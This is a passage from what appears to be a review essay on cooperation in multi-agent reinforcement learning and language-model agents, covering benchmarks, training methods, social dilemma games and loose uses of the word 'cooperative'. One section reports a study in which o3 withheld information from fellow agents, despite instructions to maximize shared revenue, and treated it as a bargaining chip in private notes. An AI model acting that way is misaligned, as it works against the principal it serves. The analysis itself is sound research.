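Programs written by different models also worked together, and they scored higher than earlier methods had when paired across their own runs. Having the same model as author is therefore unlikely to explain why programs from separate runs of one model work together. Memorized solutions are also an unlikely explanation, because GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six test kitchens and the programs also did well in two new kitchens that the researchers had designed.

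The instruction to work with strangers mattered. When Chirra and colleagues instead told the models to maximize their self-play score, more capable models scored higher with their own copies, but the gap between self-play and cross-play also grew. More capable models were therefore better at whichever task they were given, including developing conventions that no other agents could follow.

In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues also tested agents with bots trained on records of human games, and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows conventions used by human players:

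| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO with high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid with GPT-6 Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The first agent learned with IPPO and an incentive to keep its choices varied during training. It lost almost nothing in cross-play but did very badly with Will-Hanabi, so good scores between separate runs of one method don't ensure good scores with other partners. A written description of the human conventions raised the score of Claude Fable 5.1's programs with Will-Hanabi from 14.87 to 20.25. The hybrid, a neural network that learned by self-play with a penalty for departing from a program's choices, scored higher with Will-Hanabi than the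 21.05 Will-Hanabi scored with a copy of itself.

Agents may also meet new partners in unfamiliar environments. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) found that self-play across many different kitchens produced agents that could work with new partners, including people, in kitchens they had never seen. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained this way still formed conventions in a task where two agents had to meet at the same goal. With a new partner and new goal locations, they scored about half as much as agents trained with a varied population of partners across many environments. The agents trained with varied partners also earned the highest average score in an Overcooked test with 73 people, even though they had never trained in the test kitchens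 and most of the agents they beat had.

### Melting Pot

In these tests, a stranger wants the same outcome as the agent it meets. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) tests agents with strangers who may have other interests. Melting Pot has 21 games, ranging from pure competition to pure common interest, and about 85 test scenarios. Each scenario puts agents in a game they know with a background population of bots they haven't met. The bots are a minority in some scenarios and a majority in others.

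The researchers trained two versions of each of three algorithms: A3C, V-MPO and OPRE. In one version, every agent maximized its own reward. In the other, called "prosocial", every agent maximized a shared reward, the group's average. The researchers did not use the prosocial version in the purely competitive games, where the average is always zero. Each agent trained for a billion steps with the other members of its group and was then tested with the bots without further training.

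Overall, the agents with a shared reward did worse than those with individual rewards. In Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, the shared-reward versions of A3C and OPRE scored about as well as the individual-reward versions in training, but much closer to random play in the test scenarios. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. That explanation fits Stag Hunt better than Bach or Stravinsky, where agents that care only about the total may have no preference between the two concerts. A group could settle on one concert by convention and then meet bots that insist on the other.

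The result was the opposite in Clean Up, where only agents with a shared reward learned to play significantly better than random. Agents with individual rewards also failed at this game in *SocialJax*.

Leibo and colleagues also found that the bots earned more, on average, alongside agents trained on a shared reward. The exceptions were the Chemistry and Collaborative Cooking games, where the shared-reward agents had learned the task badly, perhaps because some had become lazy. In Chicken, the bots earned much more, but their earnings were slightly less equal, probably because not every bot could find a cooperative agent to exploit.

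### Whose reward the score counts

Melting Pot's main score is the average reward of the agents under test and leaves out the bots' rewards. That choice affects which agents look best. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that faces a defector can produce these results:

| | Agent's reward | Co-player's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 1 | 1 | 2 |

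Defecting is better by the agent's own reward, but cooperating is better by both of the other measures. An agent trained to maximize the total is doing what it was trained to do when it cooperates here, yet this would still count as a failure under Melting Pot's main score. Whether that is fair depends on whose agent it is. If a neighbour's robot strips the plants, the farmer loses fruit and gains nothing from a higher total.

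Experience with defectors wouldn't necessarily protect an agent trained on a shared reward, because cooperating with a defector still gives the higher total in a single round. The same is true in the Stag Hunt, where hunting the stag alongside someone who hunts hares gives a total of 3, while hunting hares with them gives 2. The agent would have a reason to retaliate only if that made the co-player behave better later. An agent that maximizes its own reward can learn to defect against defectors. Leibo and colleagues conclude that doing well in Melting Pot requires a balance of selfishness and concern for others that depends on the situation.

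Melting Pot draws each player independently from the trained group, so a team may not have exactly two cleaners and three pickers. Some scenarios fill every place with copies of a single agent. In one of the Chemistry games, OPRE agents did well in training and in other scenarios but badly when grouped with copies of themselves, because some had learned to do one part of the work and leave the rest to others.

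*From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (2023) reports that, in a mixed-motive game, populations trained with reward sharing did better than populations that learned separately, and it links their advantage to specialized roles. This result is compatible with Melting Pot's, though the two seem to conflict. The paper compares the performance of whole populations, which can benefit from a division of labour that would leave their members performing poorly with unfamiliar partners. It also compares reward sharing with "self-supervised" learning, in which agents generate their own motivation, whereas Melting Pot's comparison was with individual rewards from the game.

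### Telling the failures apart

Agents can do poorly with unfamiliar partners because of mismatched conventions, exploitation or poor learning, and the remedies differ. Mismatched conventions hurt both agents. In a game that rewards two agents only for pulling the same lever, they get nothing if they pull different ones, though either would have pulled the other's lever if it had known which one. Such agents need a way to choose compatible policies, such as Other-Play or a written description of the conventions.

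When a defector exploits an agent, the agent loses and the defector gains, so comparing their rewards usually reveals the exploitation. Other-Play would not help, because "cooperate" and "defect" are not interchangeable labels. The agent needs a different goal or a policy that responds to how the other player behaves.

Poor learning is often apparent before agents meet unfamiliar partners. In Melting Pot's Collaborative Cooking games, no algorithm beat random play even with its training partners. In Overcooked, the problem was less visible because some agents did well until a new partner led them into unfamiliar positions. Varying the starting positions, as Gessler and colleagues did, can distinguish this problem from incompatible conventions.

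The choice of reward can affect whether an agent learns at all. In Coopetition-Gym, Pant and Yu compared three rewards across the same 20 games. The private reward is the agent's own payoff, and the cooperative reward is the group's average payoff. The integrated reward adds part of each partner's payoff to the agent's own, with more weight on partners the agent depends on more. In a game modelled on the Apache web-server project, three related algorithms broke down numerically in all 39 runs with the cooperative reward and all 39 with the integrated one, but in only 4 of 39 with the private reward. Pant and Yu had not established whether this was caused by the sharing or by the larger or more variable rewards that came with it. Sharing didn't always make learning harder. In a negotiation game, another algorithm ended with negative returns in three of seven runs with the private reward, but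 with positive returns under the integrated one.

The choice of reward also changed which algorithms did best. In a game modelled on Apple's App Store, the best method that trained agents independently earned 8.1% more than the best method with centralized training when rewards were private. It earned 1.7% less with the integrated reward and 3.5% less with the cooperative one. The leader changed between private and integrated rewards in 11 of the 20 games. These rankings are more informative than raw returns, which can differ across the three rewards even when behavior is the same. If two agents each have a payoff of 100 and weight each other's payoff by one half, each has an integrated return of 150 without behaving any differently. The rankings are little evidence of how well agents would work with strangers, because they reflect how well agents learn together.

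### The Melting Pot contest

A later contest tested agents from 23 teams in 51 Melting Pot scenarios that the entrants hadn't seen. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined whether the highest-scoring entries were also the most cooperative. They used a list of the cooperative abilities that each scenario demands, and a statistical model that estimated each entry's abilities from how well it did in each scenario.

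Entries with stronger cooperative abilities sometimes scored higher, but not consistently, and some lower-scoring entries appeared to be better at cooperating. The top entries were more likely than others to score well in scenarios that required no cooperation, so a team could apparently win the contest partly through those scenarios. The contest's organizers reported that the winner had used hand-written rules tailored to particular games. The estimates depend on how well the list describes each scenario, and Tešić and colleagues recommend improving the list.

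*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) places a single agent among both unfamiliar teammates and opponents, in tasks that also change. The agent looks up records of how similar players behaved and adjusts its policy to match. It did better than earlier methods in SMAC, Overcooked and Melting Pot.

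## Language-model agents as teams and as separate parties

Agents built from language models can also work towards one result or for different parties. Two copies of a model may write a program together, or one copy may negotiate for a buyer and the other for a seller. In ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning, the reward functions determine which case applies. Many language-model agents never receive a reward for the task, so one has to look instead at their instructions, earlier training and the people they work for.

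### Teams that only follow instructions

The best-known systems that combine several language models do not learn as a team. Amato describes AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev as systems that use several agents to manage the size and complexity of a single task. A developer decides in advance how the agents interact, and the agents share all their information. Because no agent maximizes a return, these systems are cooperative only in Panait and Luke's sense, which is that their builders intended the agents to work together.

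Language-model agents meant to work as a team often fail to do so. Amato cites an analysis of 1,642 runs of seven such systems, whose failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. The largest share of failures came from how the systems were organized rather than from the models. Some agents repeated finished work, and others didn't recognize that the task had ended. In a version of Overcooked where only one agent knew the recipe, agents answered requests for help more reliably than they made them.

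### Training several models on one reward

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train the models as a team instead. They treat the team as a Dec-POMDP, in which

- each agent is a language model;
- an agent's observation is the prompt it receives, and its action is its whole response;
- the state includes things the reward program can check, such as the code so far, and things it can't, such as what the user has in mind;
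- all agents receive one reward, which comes from fixed rules or from a trained model that scores their combined work;
- the horizon is the maximum number of turns.

Counting each token, or word fragment, as an action would have left fewer actions to choose from at each step, but it would have made the task far longer, and a single token rarely has a meaningful score.

Their training method, MAGRPO, works as follows:

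1. Each model receives its own prompt for the same task and writes several responses.
2. The program puts the models' first responses together, then their second responses, and so on, and scores each combination.
3. It subtracts the average return of the group from the return of each combination. The result is that combination's advantage.
4. Training makes each model more likely to write its part of the combinations with a positive advantage, and less likely to write its part of the others.

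Suppose four combinations of the two models' responses score 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The average is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5, +0.1, −0.3 and −0.3. Both models learn to write more responses like those in the first combination, even if one model contributed nothing useful to it. MAGRPO avoids training a large critic, but it does not solve the credit assignment problem.

In the coding task, two 3-billion-parameter models each write part of a Python program without communicating. One writes a helper function and the other the main function. The reward has four levels: proper definitions of both functions, valid Python code, the share of tests passed, and a "cooperation" bonus. The team gets the bonus if the main function calls the helper, and a larger one if the main function also does substantial work of its own.

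Liu and colleagues used HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, and their own CoopHumanEval, which has only problems that two programmers could sensibly divide. The table gives the share of tests passed and the share of the possible cooperation bonus earned, both in per cent:

| Method | HumanEval: tests | Bonus | CoopHumanEval: tests | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 7-billion model, trained alone | 65.6 | – | 66.7 | – |
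| Two untrained models, in parallel | 42.5 | 22.7 | 40.1 | 24.0 |
| Two untrained models, one after the other | 56.4 | 35.1 | 55.2 | 35.2 |
| MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6 | 83.4 | 71.2 | 83.7 |
| MAGRPO, several turns | 68.4 | 84.9 | 75.0 | 86.3 |

Training clearly helped the pair. But it did slightly worse than one larger model on HumanEval and slightly better on CoopHumanEval when both had a single turn. The version with several turns did better on both sets, but it also received error messages between turns.

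The bonus rose much more than the share of tests passed. It measures whether the main function uses the helper, not whether the program needed two authors. In one of the paper's examples, the main function calls the helper but also contains a complete second solution in case the helper fails. A backup like this is useful with small models that make many mistakes, but the helper adds little when the backup would have worked alone.

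The writing task shows more clearly how much the results depend on the reward. Two models with 1.7 billion parameters each summarized the same post, one briefly and one in detail. After training, the pair earned 94.5% of the possible return and wrote three times as fast as a single untrained model about the size of the two combined, which earned 36.7%. But the reward measures relative length, vocabulary and the use of linking words such as "however", and doesn't measure whether either summary is accurate.

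Good rewards are difficult to write, so Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, trained teams on comparisons in which a person or another model judges which of two results is better. On writing, coding, tool use and travel planning, this performed almost as well as training with a fixed, well-defined reward.

Other work changes the training method. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) groups responses by agent and by turn before comparing them. It reached 96.0% to 99.5% accuracy on planning tasks, compared with 14% to 47% for a single trained agent, but its average gains on coding were only 4 to 8 percentage points. *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* adds critics to reduce the noise in MAGRPO's estimates. According to Amato, this made little difference on short tasks with frequent rewards, but a critic given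 all the agents' histories did considerably better on long tasks with rare rewards.

Credit assignment has also become a research topic in its own right for teams of language-model agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists a method that adds each agent's Shapley value to the team's reward. An agent's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined the team. Amato describes another method, in which a language model uses the record of an episode to assign each agent credit for each step. The underlying model of a team has stayed the same. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) still uses a cooperative Dec-POMDP and counts messages between agents as part of their actions.

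### Splitting the team's reward

Liu and colleagues describe agents that build software together and write that "None of these agents is self-interested". They mean that no agent has interests apart from the team's. Each agent can still maximize its own reward.

They also give an example of what can go wrong if a developer divides a team's reward among its members. Two agents each choose action 1 or action 2. The team earns 10 if both choose action 1, 7 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. One way to divide these amounts is:

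| | Co-player: action 1 | Co-player: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 5, 5 | 1, 6 |
| **Action 2** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the co-player chooses action 1, an agent now does better with action 2, which gives it 6 instead of 5. If neither agent randomizes, the only equilibria are the two in which they choose different actions, and the team earns 7 instead of 10. The payoffs are ranked as in Chicken, so the developer has created a social dilemma in a task where the agents' interests did not conflict. Giving 4 to the agent that chooses action 2 alone and 3 to its partner would have kept the best outcome as an equilibrium.

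### Models in public goods games

Researchers who study language models as separate parties usually give them games from experimental economics. An early example is GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which models draw on a common resource. According to *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the smaller models in GovSim often used up the resource despite good intentions.

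Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues studied a public goods game in which seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to a common pool, which the program multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally. If all seven are in one group, each contributed token returns 0.23 to every agent, so the contributor loses 0.77 and the other six gain 1.37 in total.

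Before contributing, each agent chooses between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, an agent can spend a token to give another agent one token or to take three away. If nobody uses sanctions, each agent ends a round with 52 tokens when all contribute everything and 40 when nobody contributes.

| Model | Average contribution | Contributions of 5 or fewer | Average payoff |
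|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.71 | 0% | 46.83 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 0% | 48.07 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 69% | 39.83 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 51% | 43.49 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 7% | 43.71 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 0% | 41.47 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 30% | 36.95 |

In an earlier experiment of the same kind, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average. The last five rows show reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They contributed less than the four other models tested. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can undermine cooperation.

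The table supports a narrower conclusion. Average contributions by o3-mini rose from 9.28 to 12.57 with more reasoning, though the figures for high effort and for o1-preview each come from a single run. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly kept to a fixed contribution whatever happened, which a calculating free rider would be unlikely to do. At high effort, it earned less than the 40 tokens per round it would have received if nobody had contributed or punished. Each punishment destroys four tokens, one from the agent that punishes and three from its target.

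Newer tests don't show a general shift toward free riding either. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models for the well-known human pattern in which contributions start fairly high and then decline, and only one reproduced it. Among the eleven models with complete results, contributions ended higher than they started in seven, at the same level in three, and lower in one.

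Punishment again coincided with poor results. The models used it in nearly every run, and contributions fell furthest for the models that spent the most on it. A correlation across eleven models can't show whether punishment caused the fall or was a response to it.

Language models differ greatly in how often they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Anthropic's four leading models all cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated between 1.5% and 6.3% of the time. This suggests that a developer's training choices matter, but the comparison is between one company's large models and another's small ones, so size may explain part of the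 gap.

### The Concordia contest

Real negotiations involve talk, and their rules are less clear than those of a payoff table. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report on a 2024 contest held in five text-based settings. In one, merchants haggle over the price of fruit. In another, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders while keeping their villagers satisfied. The other three involve a strike, friends choosing a pub, and a television show whose contestants play the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt.

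Twenty-five teams submitted agents. All had to use the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed on the surrounding program, which handled tasks such as memory and calculation. As in Melting Pot, the organizers tested each agent both as the majority among unfamiliar co-players and alone in a group of them.

The average score was 0.426, where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores possible in each scenario. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple "rational" baseline agent. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the others mainly in their ability to persuade.

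These scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, since Gemma 2 was small even by 2024 standards. Several teams also reported that their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, so the teams may have fitted their agents too closely to those scenarios.

Smith and colleagues formalize each setting as a partially observable stochastic game "without Rewards". The game specifies what happens after each action but gives the agents no reward functions. The organizers scored the agents using prior knowledge of which behaviour counts as cooperative in a strike or an alliance.

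### What a prompted model is after

The missing reward functions reflect the difficulty of knowing what a language model is trying to achieve. In a game such as Gathering, an agent learns from every apple it collects. But when a researcher describes the prisoner's dilemma to a trained language model, the payoffs are only words in the prompt, and the model's parameters stay the same whether it gets 4 or 0. To say that it defected out of self-interest, we need to know its goal, and at least three things bear on that: what the prompt tells it to maximize, what its training rewarded, and what it does.

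In the public goods study, the prompts explained the rules but deliberately gave no goal. One o1-mini agent wrote that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". A Llama agent wrote that it wanted to maximize the project's earnings and, through them, its own payoff. The models must have got these aims from training or from their interpretation of what such a game is about. The reasons a model writes down may also justify its choice rather than cause it.

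A prompt can change a language-model agent's aim. Guo, Fang and colleagues used prompts to make cooperators and defectors from one model. Training can also change the aim. Language models became greedy when Piche and colleagues trained them on their own rewards, so those models did have reward functions in the game.

Sometimes a model's behaviour fits neither its own interest nor the group's. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested whether models keep public promises in six games, including the Volunteer's Dilemma, in which a volunteer gets 0, everyone else gets 1 if somebody volunteers, and all get −5 if nobody does. It counted how often a model broke its word in a way that made both itself and the group worse off. With five players, the averages ranged from 3% for GPT-5 to 14% for DeepSeek-v3.2. A selfish agent that calculated correctly would have no reason to break its word in this way.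 Some of these broken promises may have resulted from bad guesses about what the others would do.

### Help that costs nothing

A stronger test is to give models a common goal and let them help each other without losing anything. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) runs this test on ten copies of a model working for one fictional company. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. A public directory shows who holds what. An agent can request any piece and send any piece it has, as often as it likes, and it keeps a copy of what it sends. Every agent's prompt includes instructions to maximize the system's overall revenue and to cooperate with the others.

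The best policy is to ask for every missing piece, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A program that does this finishes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. To find out why models fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system makes all the requests, the models mainly have to send pieces, and when it answers all the requests, they only have to ask and submit. In separate tests, the researchers gave agents a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece they sent, and stated the best policy in the prompt.

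The first three columns give tasks completed as a percentage of the best possible, and the last two give the change from the original result:

| Model | Original | Requests automated | Sending automated | With bonus | With policy spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | +191% | +83% |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | +20% | +25% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | +75% | +99% |
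| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | +20% | +64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | −5% | +6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | +1% | +2% |

GPT-4.1-mini's main problem was competence, since it completed few tasks even when every request got an answer. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent information readily. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini failed mainly because they withheld information, since they did well when the system sent it for them.

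Other evidence about o3 supports the same conclusion. It mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage in 39% of the private notes it wrote before acting, and in one note it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The notes of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro contained no such mentions. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100.

The case against the other two, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, is weaker. Automating the requests cut o3-mini's output by two thirds, which should not have happened if its only fault had been unwillingness to send. In that condition, it answered 77% of requests but submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had everything it needed, compared with 95% originally. The many automatic requests may have distracted it. It almost never mentioned withholding in its notes. GPT-5-mini gained more from a clear statement of the policy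 than from the bonus, which suggests that it had partly failed to work out what the common goal required.

Even o3 had trouble with submitting tasks as well as with sending. When the system made o3's requests for it, o3 submitted only 43% of the tasks it could have finished. Submitting the rest would have raised both its own revenue and the group's, so unwillingness to help can't explain the shortfall.

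Yadav and colleagues describe sending information as neutral for an agent that cares only about its own revenue. That is true of a single exchange, but an agent that expects others to trade may hold information back to get something in return. o3's notes resemble those of a self-interested trader in a repeated game, and its mistake was to play that way when it had been told to maximize the total. Across the eight models tested, general capability had no clear relationship with tasks completed, so the results don't show that more capable models cooperate less. Eight models are also too few to rule out a relationship.

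### One principal or several

In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, withholding information such as "Department 8 budget" is a failure because all ten agents work for the same company. If they worked for ten competing companies, an agent that sent its employer's budget to anyone who asked would be doing its job badly.

How agents should cooperate therefore depends mainly on how many principals they serve. Suppose a seller would accept any price above 40 and a buyer would pay up to 100. A deal at any price in between creates a total gain of 60. If both are divisions of one company, the price only moves money within it, so their agents should share everything they know and close the deal. If they are separate companies, a buyer's agent that reveals the limit of 100 may end up paying 99. Both companies still want a deal, so their agents have good reason to cooperate, but not to tell each other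 everything.

Agents can be a team or separate parties whether or not they are copies of one model. Two copies that negotiate for different companies are separate parties, while models from rival developers can form a team if one customer uses them all. Agents that serve a single principal can still have different rewards. Amato mentions a system in which a manager agent sets goals for worker agents and the workers earn rewards for reaching them. The manager and the workers then have different reward functions, so the problem is no longer a Dec-POMDP.

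A single principal can correct such a conflict. It can return to one team reward, train the agents together with a method such as MAGRPO, rewrite all the prompts or replace a model that withholds information. It can also offer a sharing bonus that exists only in the prompt. If the agents belong to separate companies, somebody has to pay the bonus, and each company controls only its own agent. The companies have to rely on things like contracts and reciprocity, and each has to consider what the other's agent will do.

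This also affects how one should read a model's rate of cooperation. Suppose that the extreme rates of 71.5% and 1.5% applied to the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, and that each agent chose independently:

| Pair | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **71.5% and 71.5%** | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| **71.5% and 1.5%** | 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| **1.5% and 1.5%** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

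A principal that owns both agents should use the more cooperative model for both, and would do even better with a pair that always cooperates. If each agent has its own principal, either principal could raise its average from 2.4 to 3.1 by replacing its cooperative agent with one that always defects, as long as the other principal kept its agent and the agents met only once.

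## How the two meanings are confused in claims about AI

The word "cooperative" can describe agents that share a reward or agents that treat other parties well, so people can mistake evidence of the first for evidence of the second. The faulty inference runs like this:

1. Agents trained on a shared reward earned a high return.
2. Researchers call agents that share a reward cooperative, so these agents are cooperative.
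3. Cooperative agents help others and pass up gains that would come at others' expense.
4. These agents will therefore treat others that way, whoever the others are.

"Cooperative" describes only the reward functions in step 2, but by step 3 it describes how an agent behaves towards someone whose interests differ from its own. The training could not have tested that behaviour, because the agents all had the same interests. Step 4 then extends the claim to people and agents whose rewards were not included in training.

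Suppose that two teams of two agents play single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and that each agent's reward is its team's total payoff. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other player does, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. An agent therefore cooperates with a teammate, because the team gains 2, and defects against a member of the other team, because cooperating would lose its own team 1. In a test that paired agents only with their teammates, they would always cooperate.

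The conclusion may still be true of some agents, but only a test with outsiders can show this. In Melting Pot, for instance, the background bots usually earned more alongside agents trained on a shared reward.

### Coordination mistaken for goodwill

Nandi and Eliott (2025), in *Cooperation as a Black Box*, argue that observers mistake coordinated agents in MARL benchmarks for morally aligned ones, although the agents only maximize a shared utility. They blame the word itself, writing that "the label cooperative carries inherent normative weight". In support, they cite a study of 60 societies suggesting that people everywhere may regard several kinds of cooperative behaviour as morally good. They also cite research by Langer and colleagues on how terminology can bias people's judgments of algorithmic systems.

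One of Nandi and Eliott's examples is a group of harvesting robots that seem to cooperate because they all contribute to one harvest, but may only be following fixed paths that keep them out of each other's way. They call this coordination and suggest that cooperation would involve adapting to one another or to a shared goal, though they deliberately leave both words undefined.

Whether robots adapt to each other is a separate question from whether their interests conflict. Two robots may adjust to each other's every move but share one reward, so cooperating requires no sacrifice. A pair that follows fixed paths looks more mechanical, but it may belong to rival farmers who each gave up the chance to take the other's fruit when they agreed on those paths.

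Nandi and Eliott distinguish "sacrificial" cooperation, in which an agent accepts a loss with no assurance of a return, from "strategic" cooperation, which benefits everyone involved. They warn that people may expect the sacrificial kind from agents that only maximize a utility. They also call for a standard vocabulary, and discuss a taxonomy by Huhns and Stephens that uses "cooperation" for coordination among agents that are not antagonists and "negotiation" for coordination among competitive or self-interested ones. Under that taxonomy, players who agree not to defect in a prisoner's dilemma are negotiating.

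The paper is conceptual and documents no case of anyone trusting a system because of the label. Announcements and news reports about team games allow a partial check of its argument.

### Capture the Flag

In Capture the Flag, a mode of the video game Quake III Arena, two teams try to take each other's flag, and the team with the most captures after five minutes wins. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents on this game (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). Each agent's ultimate objective was to maximize its team's probability of winning. Because one result per match is very little to learn from, each agent also had internal rewards for events such as capturing a flag, and the training procedure adjusted these rewards to produce more wins.

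For every practice match, the program drew teammates and opponents of similar skill from the population, so the agents had no fixed partners. Jaderberg and colleagues could therefore make a better case than most for teamwork with strangers, and they concluded that the agents were "capable of cooperating with never seen before teammates", including people. Their evidence came from a tournament in which a person beat a pair of agents only with an agent as a partner, and then in 5% of matches. This is modest support, because two agents captured on average 16 more flags per match than two people did, so the agent may have won those matches largely on its own.

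The paper contains no claim that the agents would hold back against opponents. They had trained to beat them.

*Capture the Flag: the emergence of complex cooperative agents* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), an announcement for general readers, applies the word "cooperative" to the agents rather than to their rewards. It points to the billions of people who have their own goals and still form teams and societies, and presents the game as a way to investigate this. The agents, however, learned from a single signal, whether their team had won. Their internal rewards could differ, but training selected those rewards to help the team win. Unlike people in a society, teammates never had to reconcile goals of their own.

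Several news reports used broader language. Lu (2019), in *DeepMind's AI gamer is a better teammate than human players*, wrote that AIs had "mastered the art of working cooperatively". Alphr's *Google DeepMind's AI is becoming adept at team eSports* said the AI "knows how to cooperate with others", and TechSpot's headline was *AI doesn't just beat humans in Quake III, it's more cooperative, too*. These statements are defensible if they refer to cooperation with teammates, but a reader could easily take them to include cooperation with people who want something else. MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind's AI agents are better than humans at being your teammate* avoided the ambiguity by reporting that players considered the programs better teammates than most people. This matches the evidence, a survey in which participants rated the agents more collaborative than the human players.

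Some people doubted that the agents were cooperating even within their teams. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Is Learning Teamwork by Dominating in Multiplayer Video Games* reports that the AI researcher Mark Riedl thought the agents understood the game's strategies well but lacked the communication and intentional cooperation of human teams. Jaderberg told The New York Times, "How you define teamwork is not something I want to tackle", as quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *DeepMind's Gamer AI is Better At Co-op Mode Than Human Players*. But he pointed out that an agent that waits in the enemy base for the flag to reappear must be relying on its teammates.

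The agents also learned to shoot their own teammates in the back, because a bug in the game turned the shot into a burst of speed. The agents shared a reward that depended only on the team's result, so the shot was a form of help, though between people it might look like betrayal.

### OpenAI Five and hide-and-seek

In April 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that OpenAI Five had beaten the world champions at Dota 2, and that people could play on the same team as its neural networks. The company wrote that it had easily "turned a competitive AI into a cooperative one", and said this made it hopeful that future AI systems could be very beneficial for humans, "given active development effort".

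The change let people control some of the heroes on OpenAI Five's team. Both before and after it, OpenAI Five cooperated with its teammates and competed against the other team. During training, OpenAI had given heroes a higher reward when their opponents did worse.

One player, Sheever, said that a hero on her side "gave his life for me". Under full team spirit, a hero that dies so that its team can gain more loses none of its own reward, so its death is not the kind of sacrifice that would help predict how it would treat outsiders.

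OpenAI's more specific claims were careful. It described the system's ability to play with people as rudimentary, said it was surprised that this worked as well as it did after the system had trained only with copies of itself, and listed "true human-AI cooperation" as something still to pursue. The hopeful sentence claims more, because helping people win a match when they and the AI share the goal of winning is different from being good for people in general.

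*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), OpenAI's paper on its hide-and-seek experiment, uses different language. It reports that competing teams of hiders and seekers went through six phases of strategy, and that agents learned to build shelters from movable boxes. It calls the joint behaviour "coordination". OpenAI's announcement, *Emergent tool use*, also stresses tools and complexity. Neither text presents the agents as having goodwill towards anyone.

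None of these sources contains the whole inference. The broader statements describe the agents as cooperative without specifying towards whom. They are evidence that the ambiguity is common, but they don't show that many people draw the false conclusion.

### What team training teaches about outsiders

Baker, the hide-and-seek paper's first author, soon turned to the problem that team games leave out. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) observed that "the real world is not zero-sum nor does it have fixed teams". Baker also rejected training agents to always cooperate, because they would meet uncooperative people and programs, and nobody could predict how they would react if they had seen only cooperation in training.

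Baker's method works as follows:

1. At the start of each practice game, the program randomly divides the agents into groups and draws how much reward the members of each group share.
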